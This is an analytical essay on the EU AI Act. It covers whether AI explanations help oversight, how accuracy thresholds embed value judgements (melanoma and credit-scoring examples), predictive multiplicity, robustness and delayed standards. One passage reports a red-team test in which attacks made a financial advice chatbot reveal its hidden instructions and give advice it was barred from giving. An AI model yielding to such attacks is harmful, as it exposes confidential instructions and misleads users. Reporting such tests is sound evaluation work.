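In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system with or without an explanation in ordinary language. Explanations made participants more likely to follow correct advice (74.6% of cases with explanations, 69.9% without), but no better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

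If the model scored 80 of 100 loan applications correctly and 20 wrongly, these rates would give about 67 good decisions with explanations and 64 without. The bank would see an improvement, but the officers would catch about eight of the 20 wrong scores either way, so the explanations would not help the other twelve applicants.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on the AI, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and could switch after seeing the AI's suggestion. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people without experience of AI switched 73.3% of the time if they saw a text explanation. People with experience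 switched most often when they saw a bar chart, in 59.0% of cases. The paper reports these two percentages descriptively and does not test them statistically.

Results also depend on the task. Across the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations led to the best recovery from AI errors in one task. In another task, explanations had the lowest recovery rate and showing the AI's predicted probabilities had the highest, but these differences were not statistically significant.

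None of these experiments tested experienced loan officers on real applications. Such officers might do better than the participants or be more used to agreeing with the system's output. The results still undermine the assumption that adding an explanation is enough to make oversight work. They also show why a provider should report responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, since an average across both can improve while officers catch no more errors.

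A loan officer may not understand the explanation. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI. One called the explanation method SHAP too technical for most end users. Others worried that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the Act.

### When a language model gives the reasons

Language models are attractive for this purpose because they can produce fluent explanations of their own outputs. If recruitment software built on such a model rejects a candidate, the recruiter can ask it why. But the model generates its answer in the same way as any other text. The answer may describe what lowered the candidate's score, or it may only give what a person would consider a good reason for rejecting such a CV.

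The provider can test the stated reason by changing the input. If the reason is a two-year gap in employment, the provider can fill the gap in a copy of the CV and run it again. If the score stays the same, the gap was not needed for the rejection. It might still have contributed, because another weakness could have kept the score low on its own, so the provider should also test changing several weaknesses at once. The recruitment checklist by Punzi and colleagues calls for this kind of evidence.

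Companies may also use a language model to put another model's decision into words, for instance by turning a credit model's output into a letter. The risk is that the explanation draws on general knowledge instead of the facts of the case. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests for this by taking models that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk and removing the most important input from each. Because blood glucose generally matters for diabetes, a language model may cite it even when the predictive model can no longer use it.

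The test then turns each explanation into five predictions about what the model would do if the person's data were different. An auditor could use a similar check on a letter refusing credit. If the letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason, it implies that lower debts would have helped, and the auditor can test this by running the credit model with lower debts.

Interpretability researchers instead study the calculations inside a language model. One common tool separates the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, such as late payment. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could identify which of these features mattered. The researchers altered 116 features one at a time and compared the effects with the SHAP values. The correlation was between 0.26 and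 0.28 for how much a feature mattered, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and there was no significant agreement on whether the feature pushed the output up or down.

A compliance file must show at least which way a factor pushed the decision, so this combination of tools is not ready to be the main evidence. It could still suggest what to test. If a feature related to nationality is active when the model processes certain bank statements, the provider can change the nationality in those statements and see whether the score changes. A provider that can only access another company's model over the internet usually cannot look inside it, so it would have to rely on such input tests or on what the supplier agrees to disclose.

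### Simple models as an alternative

Many of these difficulties shrink if the firm uses a model that people can read, and the available measurements on tables of data suggest that such a model can predict about as well as a more complex one. Bordt and colleagues found that linear regression and a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, performed comparably on a diabetes data set and agreed on 94% of predictions. On breast cancer data, the two kinds of model had similarly low error rates. Rudin's project on electrical failures also supports this conclusion. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. Two of the eight experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed saw this as a basic trade-off, but they were giving opinions, not reporting measurements.

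These are small or specialised data sets, and a lender with millions of records might gain more from a complex model. A difference of one percentage point could also be worth a lot of money to a large bank. The firm can measure the difference by building both models and comparing them on the same loans, which costs little compared with developing the product.

A simple model doesn't remove every choice about how to explain a decision. In a linear model, as Thackshanaramana shows, the SHAP value of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose a scorecard deducts 20 points for each missed payment and one point for each percentage point of income spent on debt. The applicant has missed two payments and spends 46%:

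| Comparison group | Points lost through missed payments | Points lost through debt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 0.5 missed payments and 30% of income | 30 | 16 |
| Average of 1.8 missed payments and 20% of income | 4 | 26 |

The main reason changes again, but this time the bank can also give the applicant the scorecard itself. She can see that one missed payment counts against her as much as 20 percentage points of debt, and work out the effect of any change without relying on the bank's choice of comparison.

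An additive model is a middle course between a scorecard and a neural network. Each input has its own curve, which can bend in any way, and the score is the sum of the values on the curves. The model can capture a risk that rises slowly at first and then steeply, but it cannot treat debt as worse for people with short employment histories unless the engineer adds a separate term for that combination. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* notes that SHAP values exactly describe the behaviour of an additive model without such terms. If the effect of one input depends on another, a plot of SHAP values can slope the wrong way, as in the paper's heart disease example.

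This route is much harder for scans and long documents, where providers will have to depend more on testing.

### What each audience can rely on

A supervisory authority should treat SHAP or LIME results in the technical file as the provider's account of the model and test the model itself. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can submit cases to a model no longer needs the provider's explanations, since she can check directly whether it treats men and women differently. An explanation can still suggest which cases to submit, so the file should record the method, the settings, the reference population and how much the results varied between runs. Without these, the authority could not reproduce the explanation or tell whether the provider had picked one favourable to itself.

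The bank, as deployer, can reasonably rely on an overall ranking of which inputs matter to the model, provided the firm has checked that the ranking is stable. It should be more careful with the main reason given for an individual refusal. Before buying the system, it can ask the firm to explain the same 100 refusals five times and count how often the main reason changes. It should also insist on one fixed reference population, so that two applicants with the same data get the same reasons.

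Showing loan officers a list of reasons is weak evidence that they can oversee the system. The provider could give them past applications with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and measure how many wrong scores they override with and without the explanation. If the explanation makes no difference, a display of the model's uncertainty or a warning about unusual applications might work better. The provider should test those too, because the experiments don't suggest that one format will suit every task.

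Even with a complex model, a bank can give an applicant reliable information if it states only what it can check, such as the data it used and a counterfactual with its conditions. This helps someone who wants to succeed next time, but is less useful to someone who thinks the refusal was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) concludes that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors are of limited value for contesting a decision, and gives the example of a person refused because many of her neighbours had defaulted. She can challenge that reason only if she knows about it, so the bank should disclose such inputs even if SHAP gives them only a small share.

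## Whether an appropriate level of accuracy can be set without value judgements

A bank can check that the reasons in a refusal letter are true of its model without knowing whether the model is good enough to use for refusals. The Act leaves engineers to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that engineers cannot work this out from data, because every performance test involves four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what result to require. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is technical in form but also determines which errors and harms count. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

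### Selecting metrics

They begin with an app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Suppose 10,000 people use such a tool and 20 of them have melanoma. Software that always answers "no" is right about 9,980 people, which is also 99.8%. Compare it with a detector that recognises 90% of melanomas (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of healthy people (its specificity):

| | Always "no" | Detector |
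|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 18 |
| Melanomas missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 499 |
| Accuracy: correct answers ÷ all answers | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall, another name for sensitivity: melanomas found ÷ all melanomas | 0% | 90% |
| Precision: melanomas found ÷ all alarms | No alarms | 3.5% |

By accuracy, the useless tool is better, because accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. To weight them differently, let *r* be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed melanoma. The total cost of a tool is then

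*r* × misses + false alarms.

If one miss counts as *r* false alarms, the useless tool's weighted errors total 20*r* and the detector's total 2*r* + 499. When *r* is 10, the useless tool has the lower total, 200 compared with 519. The detector has the lower total only when *r* is above about 28. No provision of the Act specifies *r*.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the objection that using a factor of this kind assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. Some people reject that on ethical grounds. But a hospital that declines to name a ratio still has to decide whether to use the detector. If it does, it accepts 499 false alarms for 18 cancers found.

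The ratio also determines the best cut-off, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains. If a model's probabilities are reliable, the least harmful policy on average is to raise an alarm whenever the probability is at least 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). With a ratio of 10, that means raising an alarm for anyone with at least a 9.1% chance of melanoma. The same formula gives the ratio implied by an existing cut-off. A bank that refuses everyone with at least a 10% chance of default is treating a default as nine times as bad as turning away a reliable borrower, even if nobody at the bank has considered that ratio.

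The scoring firm's model caught 310 of 500 defaulters and would have refused 1,330 of 9,500 reliable borrowers. It is 84.8% accurate in the machine learning sense, compared with 95% for approving everybody. It is better than approving everybody only if one default is worse than about 4.3 wrongful refusals.

Engineers often use accuracy anyway. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. A firm that follows common practice therefore gives both kinds of error equal weight without deciding to.

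### Balancing several metrics

Suppose a rival company offers a more selective detector, which recognises only 80% of melanomas but clears 99% of healthy people. It finds 16 melanomas, misses 4 and raises about 100 false alarms. A hospital that wants a single figure for comparing it with the more sensitive detector has several formulas to choose from. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The *F*-score combines precision and recall:

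*F* = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall ÷ (*β*² × precision + recall),

where a higher *β* gives recall more weight.

| | Sensitive detector | Selective detector | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 89.5% | Sensitive |
| *F*-score, *β* = 1 | 0.07 | 0.24 | Selective |
| *F*-score, *β* = 2 | 0.15 | 0.41 | Selective |
| Cost if a miss equals 100 false alarms | 699 | 500 | Selective |
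| Cost if a miss equals 300 false alarms | 1,099 | 1,300 | Sensitive |

If errors are weighted by their harm, the detectors tie when a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The *F*-score is higher for the sensitive detector only when *β* exceeds about 12, a number that a dermatologist who had settled on a ratio of 200 would have no reason to guess. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue more generally that because the effect of *β* isn't linear, developers find it hard to express a priority in the score and auditors find it hard to infer one from it.

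Some consider it more transparent to report each metric separately. Annex IV requires providers to report accuracy separately for particular groups, but does not explicitly require them to report each metric separately. Separate reporting also leaves the provider with a choice, because it must then set one minimum for recall and another for precision.

Metrics that avoid a fixed cut-off also contain assumptions about how much each kind of error matters. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless mole. The scoring firm used the same measure to compare pairs of borrowers. According to Flores and colleagues, AUROC in effect averages over many ratios of the harm of a missed cancer to the harm of a false alarm and weights them by how often the model produces each score, so the importance given to a missed cancer depends on the model. The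 Brier score, which is the average of (outcome − predicted probability)², weights all cut-offs from 0 to 100% equally, including ones that no doctor would defend.

One proposal is to average only over a plausible range, such as cut-offs between 5% and 20%, so that people have to agree on less. Suppose some doctors think a missed melanoma is as bad as 30 false alarms and others say 150. Across that whole range, the selective detector does less harm than both the sensitive detector and the useless tool, so the hospital can buy it without deciding which doctors are right. If some doctors say 300, the selective detector is no longer the best choice on every view, and the hospital has to decide whose view to accept.

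Results over a range can also be expressed as net benefit, a form that doctors understand. To calculate it, the number of false alarms is divided by *r* and subtracted from the number of cancers found. At a ratio of 50, the sensitive detector's net benefit is 18 − (499 ÷ 50), or about 8, so using it is as good as finding eight melanomas with no false alarms. The selective detector's net benefit is 14.

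### Measuring on representative data

A test with 20 melanomas is too small to support the claim of 90% sensitivity. If a detector finds 18 of 20, its true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. For larger samples, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of melanomas. A margin of 3 percentage points requires about 384 melanomas. At 20 per 10,000 people, the developer would have to examine a random sample of some 192,000.

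Collecting pictures of known melanomas is much cheaper. Suppose the developer tests the sensitive detector on 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles. It finds 900 of the melanomas and raises 50 false alarms, so 95% of its alarms are right, compared with 3.5% in the general population. The figure is higher only because melanoma is 250 times as common in the test. A provider that printed the 95% in its instructions for use would mislead clinics that screen the public.

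In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the draft Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argued that "sufficiently representative" means nothing for test data unless the developer draws them at random from a well-defined population after training the model. They accepted that testers may sample critical cases more often if they adjust the metrics and justify this mathematically. They also warned against permanent official test sets, because information about the cases would eventually leak into training. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification group that would gain business from mandatory testing, but the statistical argument is sound.

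A developer who samples test patients at random still has to decide which groups deserve a precise measurement. Suppose the detector finds 350 of 380 test melanomas on light skin and 10 of 20 on dark skin. It finds 90% overall, 92% on light skin and 50% on dark skin. With only 20 cases, the last figure is very uncertain, and random samples from a mostly light-skinned population would keep including too few melanomas on dark skin. To measure accuracy as precisely for patients with dark skin, the developer has to spend more on each of them.

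Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of black patients and still contain hardly any black women. If there are several pictures of each patient, the developer should probably keep them together in either the training or the test data, since the aim is to predict results for new patients. But this makes it harder to balance features of the pictures, such as the camera used. A developer can use statistics to work out how many cases a given precision requires, but not to decide which comparisons between patient groups or cameras to give up when there are too few cases.

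### Setting the threshold

Setting the required accuracy by comparison with humans still means choosing between the average human and the best, and deciding whether software must outperform humans on every metric. Suppose dermatologists recognise 85% of melanomas and clear 97% of healthy people. In the same population of 10,000, they find 17 melanomas and raise about 299 false alarms. The sensitive detector finds one more melanoma and raises 200 more false alarms. Schnurr proposes that a system should be at least as accurate as the average human, but applying that rule here requires somebody to decide whether finding one more melanoma justifies 200 more false alarms.

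The appropriate level of accuracy also depends on what the detector is used for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-ups of high-risk patients. A lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner or helps a hospital decide which patients a specialist should see first. One could also require software to be more accurate than people because its decisions are harder to contest. If a procedure is entirely new, there is no human performance to compare it with, so the provider has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

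Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, try to make this judgement visible. For robustness tests of generative AI, they set the required pass rate at

max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop).

If a provider claims that its system withstands 92% of attacks, and the tolerated drop is 5 points and the minimum is 85%, the system has to withstand at least 87%. The software records all three numbers and their sources, so an auditor can dispute them. Paul and Nandy tried this on a financial advice chatbot that they classed as high-risk. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice it was not supposed to give, and the chatbot failed on both counts.

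A provider can lower the accuracy requirement by claiming less for its system, but only down to a set minimum, so that minimum largely determines how accurate the system must be. Paul and Nandy would take the minimum from a future harmonised standard or a published benchmark, though a benchmark can only compare systems, not show that any of them is good enough.

### When equally accurate models disagree

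Suppose the scoring firm has two models and each is wrong about 1,500 of 10,000 borrowers. If they are wrong about entirely different people, 3,000 borrowers would get a different decision depending on which model the firm sold. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's overall accuracy is not enough for the person whose case the model decides.

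They start with the most accurate model the developer can find, *g*₀, and gather all models of the same type that come close to it:

*R* = { *g* : accuracy(*g*) ≥ accuracy(*g*₀) − *ε* }.

A person's conflict ratio is the number of models in *R* that give the less common answer for that person, divided by the total number of models. If 110 of 200 models approve an applicant and 90 refuse her, her conflict ratio is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. A second measure, *δ*-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level *δ*.

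Developers can rarely train every possible model, so Frohnapfel and colleagues tested whether a few hundred are enough to show where models' predictions conflict. In artificial data where the right answer for half the cases was random, 10,000 models trained on the same sample mostly gave the same predictions. Training 200 models, each on its own random resample of the data (bootstrapping), revealed most of the conflict. Data on employment in California gave a similar result, and across further data sets, including two on credit risk, resampling nearly always revealed more conflict than reusing the same sample. On a simplified version of the COMPAS data on reoffending, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for an exhaustive search that found more than two million models.

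These percentages are less alarming than they look, because a person counts even if only one model gives a different prediction. They also depend on the tolerance *ε*, the accuracy gap somebody must choose to decide which models are "equally accurate". In the employment experiment it was 10 percentage points, so a model that was 67.6% accurate counted as comparable to the best one, at 77.6%. Few firms would regard those two as interchangeable, and a tighter tolerance can only reduce the number of people with conflicting predictions.

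Frohnapfel and colleagues read Article 15 together with Annex IV and Article 13, which mention accuracy for "specific persons". They conclude that providers must inform authorities and deployers about performance for individuals, and that providers could comply by giving deployers a tool to calculate each person's conflict ratio. They also recommend that deployers involve a human in cases of high conflict, but accept that the Act does not require this.

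The legal conclusion is doubtful. Both provisions refer to specific persons or groups, Article 13 adds "when appropriate", and a provider cannot measure accuracy for an applicant before she has had the chance to repay. The conflict ratio also measures how far a decision depended on arbitrary choices during development, rather than its accuracy, since 200 models can agree about someone and all be wrong. That is still worth knowing before a bank refuses a loan. The bank would then have to decide whether an applicant gets a second review at a ratio of 0.3 or only at 0.4, and so how to divide its loan officers' time among applicants.

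### Robust in what respect, and against what

Article 15 also requires robustness, and here it is unclear even what to measure. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a system is never simply robust. Someone has to say which aspect of its performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it should withstand ("robustness to what"). A test then has the form

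normal performance − performance under disturbance ≤ tolerance,

and all the terms need a decision. The scoring firm found that its model caught 3 percentage points fewer defaulters when income data were missing. That does not reveal whether the model also refused more reliable borrowers, or how it copes with other errors in the data.

Researchers define robustness differently. In a discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes it to mean that a system keeps working as intended when people deliberately try to get round its safeguards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also includes gradual changes in the data, faulty components and safe recovery from failure, and suggests checking whether developers have tested the system by deliberately introducing faults. A firm could do well under one definition without having run most of the tests relevant to the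 other.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the right tests depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, where tampering with the images is a plausible risk, and the researchers tested the network against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The second looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The main worry there was a change in population, so the researchers trained the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared AUROC before and after the disturbance, but neither set of tests would have revealed the other system's main weakness.

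They therefore propose standards in layers. General standards would set shared terms and principles. Standards for each field would list the disturbances that matter there, their causes, and the stage of development when they should be dealt with. The European standards organisations would also keep a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and practical experience. These additions would be for information only until the organisations updated their official recommendations.

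A lender would get much more useful guidance from a list that included missing income, false statements and a sudden recession than from the words "as resilient as possible". But the lender would still not know how much worse the model is allowed to perform in a recession. Tamponi and colleagues say that riskier uses call for less tolerance, but they do not say how much less. Providers also have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass, so the organisations would need to select contributions independently.

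### Whether purpose and the state of the art settle the level

Defenders of Article 15 can reply that providers must choose a level of accuracy that suits the system's intended purpose and takes account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The intended purpose narrows the choice considerably. Suppose the sensitive detector is for specialist clinics, where 5% of patients have melanoma. Among 10,000 patients, it finds 450 of 500 melanomas and raises 475 false alarms. It now beats the useless tool if a miss is at least slightly worse than a false alarm, which hardly anyone would dispute. In the general population, a miss had to be 28 times as bad. The sensitive detector also beats the selective one if a miss is worse than about eight false alarms, down from 200. In some settings, then, people with quite different values should reach the same decision.

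This works only if the provider states the purpose precisely. "Detecting skin cancer", for example, is too broad because it covers use both in the clinic and among the general public. Nessler and colleagues objected that asking only for an intended purpose encourages careless engineering. They wanted a description that included the equipment, the patients and the region, so that independent engineers could draw random cases from it.

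The state of the art excludes systems that are worse than an available alternative in every respect. It does not settle the choice between the sensitive and the selective detector, because each makes fewer errors of one kind. It also cannot establish that the best available system is good enough, because every model for predicting some kind of behaviour may be poor.

Specifying a lending system's purpose as "consumer loans of up to €20,000 in Germany" fixes the population but doesn't show how to weigh the bank's losses against the applicant's, which is the main conflict in lending. The bank bears much of the cost of a default, while a wrongful refusal harms a reliable applicant. In cancer diagnosis, the same patient faces both a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy, so a doctor can at least ask which the patient fears more. Patients may answer differently, as Flores and colleagues note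 about prostate cancer, where unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction.

### How medical regulators set thresholds

Medical regulators already make such decisions product by product. In July 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked an advisory panel to recommend acceptable thresholds of sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis by software that analyses skin lesions, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2022). The FDA also asked whether the correct diagnosis in a test should be established by a laboratory examination of the tissue, the consensus of several dermatologists, or the opinion of one. The Hospitalist reports that the panel distinguished between types of user as well as diagnoses, and took no formal votes.

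The panel also had to deal with unrepresentative data. According to the FDA's record of the meeting, members unanimously supported including patients of all skin types. They would still let a study go ahead without all skin types, although this raised the concern that companies might lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned patients later. No statistical method could have produced this compromise between faster access to a product and equal evidence for everyone.

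The EU has gone further for some diagnostic tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets common specifications for certain tests in class D, the highest-risk class, which includes tests for HIV and hepatitis C. As under the AI Act, manufacturers who depart from these specifications must show that their own solution is at least equivalent, according to the European Commission. MedTech Dive reports that the trade association MedTech Europe objected that some samples required by the draft were very hard to find, but the Commission kept disputed parts of the text.

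Case-by-case thresholds are therefore workable, but setting them still required value judgements in these examples. Public bodies made those judgements for one narrow type of product at a time, after hearing from specialists and industry. A laboratory can also confirm whether somebody has HIV or melanoma, whereas a regulator setting a threshold for credit models would have to rely on estimates of whether rejected applicants, the people most affected, would have repaid.

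### Who should choose

Nessler and colleagues want minimum performance requirements, derived from a risk analysis, to be a mandatory core of every conformity assessment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think uniform thresholds cannot work for uses as varied as those the Act covers. They want providers to deliberate and document their reasons, and authorities to have the expertise to examine those reasons. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Nessler and colleagues want a separate minimum for each application and accept that setting it is delicate and involves ethics. The two groups disagree about how far a written justification can be trusted when no minimum has been set.

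For credit scoring, it cannot be trusted very far. The scoring firm knows its model best, but it sells to banks, so it has a commercial reason to count defaults more heavily than wrongful refusals. A standard written for credit scoring could take many decisions out of its hands and would still leave others open:

| Subject | What a standard could fix | What remains political |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Definition of default; separate figures for missed defaulters and refused reliable borrowers | How many wrongful refusals one avoided default is worth |
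| Test data | Sampling method; minimum number of defaulters; method of estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved | Which groups to measure precisely when their data are scarce |
| Group differences | Formula and allowance for chance | Largest acceptable difference |
| Conflict between models | Number of models to train and how to vary them | Level of conflict at which an applicant gets human review |
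| Robustness | Disturbances to test | Largest acceptable fall in performance |

A standard could also require the firm to publish how many times worse than a wrongful refusal a default must be for its model to do better than approving everybody. Here the threshold is about 4.3. Suppose a bank loses €10,000 on a default and forgoes €500 in profit when it turns away a reliable borrower. If only the bank's losses count, a default is 20 times as bad, well above the threshold. But if a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant €2,000, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the ratio drops to 4, and the bank would do less harm by approving everyone. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would raise the ratio again.

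An economist can estimate each of these amounts, but a legislator, or a financial supervisor that answers to one, should decide whether the calculation includes the applicant's €2,000. The Act currently leaves that decision to the firm.

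## Whether technical standards are filling the gap, and who answers for them

The firm cannot yet use a harmonised standard to make that decision. CEN and CENELEC set up a committee for AI standards in June 2021, but by October 2026 only one of its standards had legal effect under the Act. That standard governs how a provider organises its work, so the firm cannot use it to judge whether a credit model is accurate enough.

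### Two requests and a moving deadline

National standards bodies appoint the experts on the committee, known as JTC 21. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. In June 2025 it replaced this with a second request, C(2025) 3871, which takes account of the final text. Someone drafting the transparency standard in mid-2023 could not have known that the final Article 13 would ask for information on explaining and interpreting a system's output.

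Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards would miss their August deadline. CEN-CENELEC said the work would extend into 2026 so that the standards could reflect the state of the art and have the consensus of European stakeholders. By October 2025, its target for the key standards was the last quarter of 2026. That quarter is nearly over, and in October 2026 the European Parliament still described all but one of them as in development.

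Consensus among so many parties takes time, but the drafts also had basic faults. In February 2025, six months before the original deadline, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all of them. The Commission described the results a year later in a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The main problems, which a committee would ideally settle near the start of a project, were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

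Fundamental rights made harmonised standards harder to write, because such standards had mostly dealt with product safety. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that bringing fundamental rights into such a law "might appear as a new challenge".

The delay in the standards, which lawmakers mention in recital 2 of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, helped to postpone the high-risk duties. Companies with experts on the committee gained time because the committee was slow. There is no sign that anyone held up the work on purpose, but the incentive to delay is bad. It should be weaker now that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

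### Skipping the final vote

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which interested parties comment on the draft through their national standards bodies, and then a formal vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains how the two organisations shortened this procedure in October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its enquiry had a positive outcome.

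If CEN and CENELEC publish a standard without the vote, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. Suppose a consumer group points out that a draft on bias lets providers compare men with women and ignore every other group. If the enquiry is positive anyway, CEN and CENELEC publish the draft with that gap. If the Commission then cites it in the Official Journal, providers can rely on it until a second version appears.

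Experts who are already active know the drafts best, but they are also likely to have employers who can pay for them to attend constantly. A researcher or charity worker who can manage only a few meetings a year has less chance of joining the small drafting group.

CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that it consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and other social interests, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The drafting group also sends each draft to the relevant working group "for information and final comments". This lets the other experts object, but it is weaker than asking for their agreement.

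Skipping the formal vote is easier to defend for a standard that only explains how to measure something. Without a standard, each provider would invent its own method, and consumer groups could not comment on those methods either. But a faulty harmonised standard can be worse for the people affected than no standard, because a system that follows it is presumed to conform and an authority has to prove otherwise. Without the formal vote, the main safeguard is the Commission's review before it cites the standard.

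### Where each standard stands

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the major projects of the committee JTC 21 as of July 2026. The committee has split a draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight into separate parts of prEN 18229, one for each subject ("pr" marks a draft).

| Subject | Standard | Article of the Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
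| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general standard in the list; prEN 18281 covers the accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development (prEN 18281) |
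| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development |

The most awkward gap for the scoring firm is in standards for accuracy and robustness. A computer vision standard might help the maker of a melanoma detector, but not a firm whose credit model works on tables of figures. A general standard on accuracy may still be in development, since JTC 21 was working on 35 standards in July and Portail Qualité lists only the major ones.

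The firm can meanwhile use international standards. ISO and IEC have published documents on approaches to explainability, unwanted bias in classification, and the robustness of neural networks. They are also preparing one on measuring the performance of classification models, which would suit credit scoring. None of these documents gives the firm a presumption of conformity.

The timetable is tight even for the drafts that are going well. EN 18286 took about a year from its enquiry draft in October 2025 to its citation in October 2026. At that pace, a draft entering enquiry in January 2027 would gain legal effect in January 2028, a month after the duties for credit scoring begin. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but firms also need months to apply a standard, particularly if they have to collect new test data.

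### What EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard doesn't seem to have skipped the formal approval vote, because its catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that one closed on 11 June.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard above all to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. If the scoring firm follows the standard, an authority should presume that the firm has suitable procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its models, but need not presume that a particular model meets Articles 9 to 15. The firm could have an excellent procedure for checking bias and still sell a model that treats women unfairly.

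The October 2025 draft has clauses on risks, data management, verification and validation, and monitoring after sale. Several other articles of the Act also deal with these subjects, but the draft's clauses concern how the firm organises the work. Annex ZA sets out how the standard relates to the requirements of the Act that it aims to cover, and the firm should check it before claiming a presumption of conformity for anything beyond Article 17.

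The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption of conformity as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, that excludes Article 17, which EN 18286 is meant to support. The Commission evidently takes a broader view, since it requested a standard on Article 17 and then cited that standard. An authority would have little reason to challenge a quality system on this ground, but a court might one day have to decide what legal effect the citation had.

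The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI that many companies already knew, unsuitable for Article 17, although adopting it could have saved JTC 21 time. The standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A lender using ISO's definition would worry mainly about defaults, whereas the Act also requires it to consider reliable borrowers the model rejects.

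### Procedures or pass marks

The public sample of the EN 18286 draft contains the table of contents, the introduction and many of the definitions. These suggest that the standard is about procedures, since most of the headings concern topics such as policy, responsibilities, competence, documents and the supply chain. Verification and validation take up about one page out of more than 50. Because that page has to apply to lift makers, credit-scoring firms and suppliers to hospitals, it is unlikely to set a pass mark for any of them.

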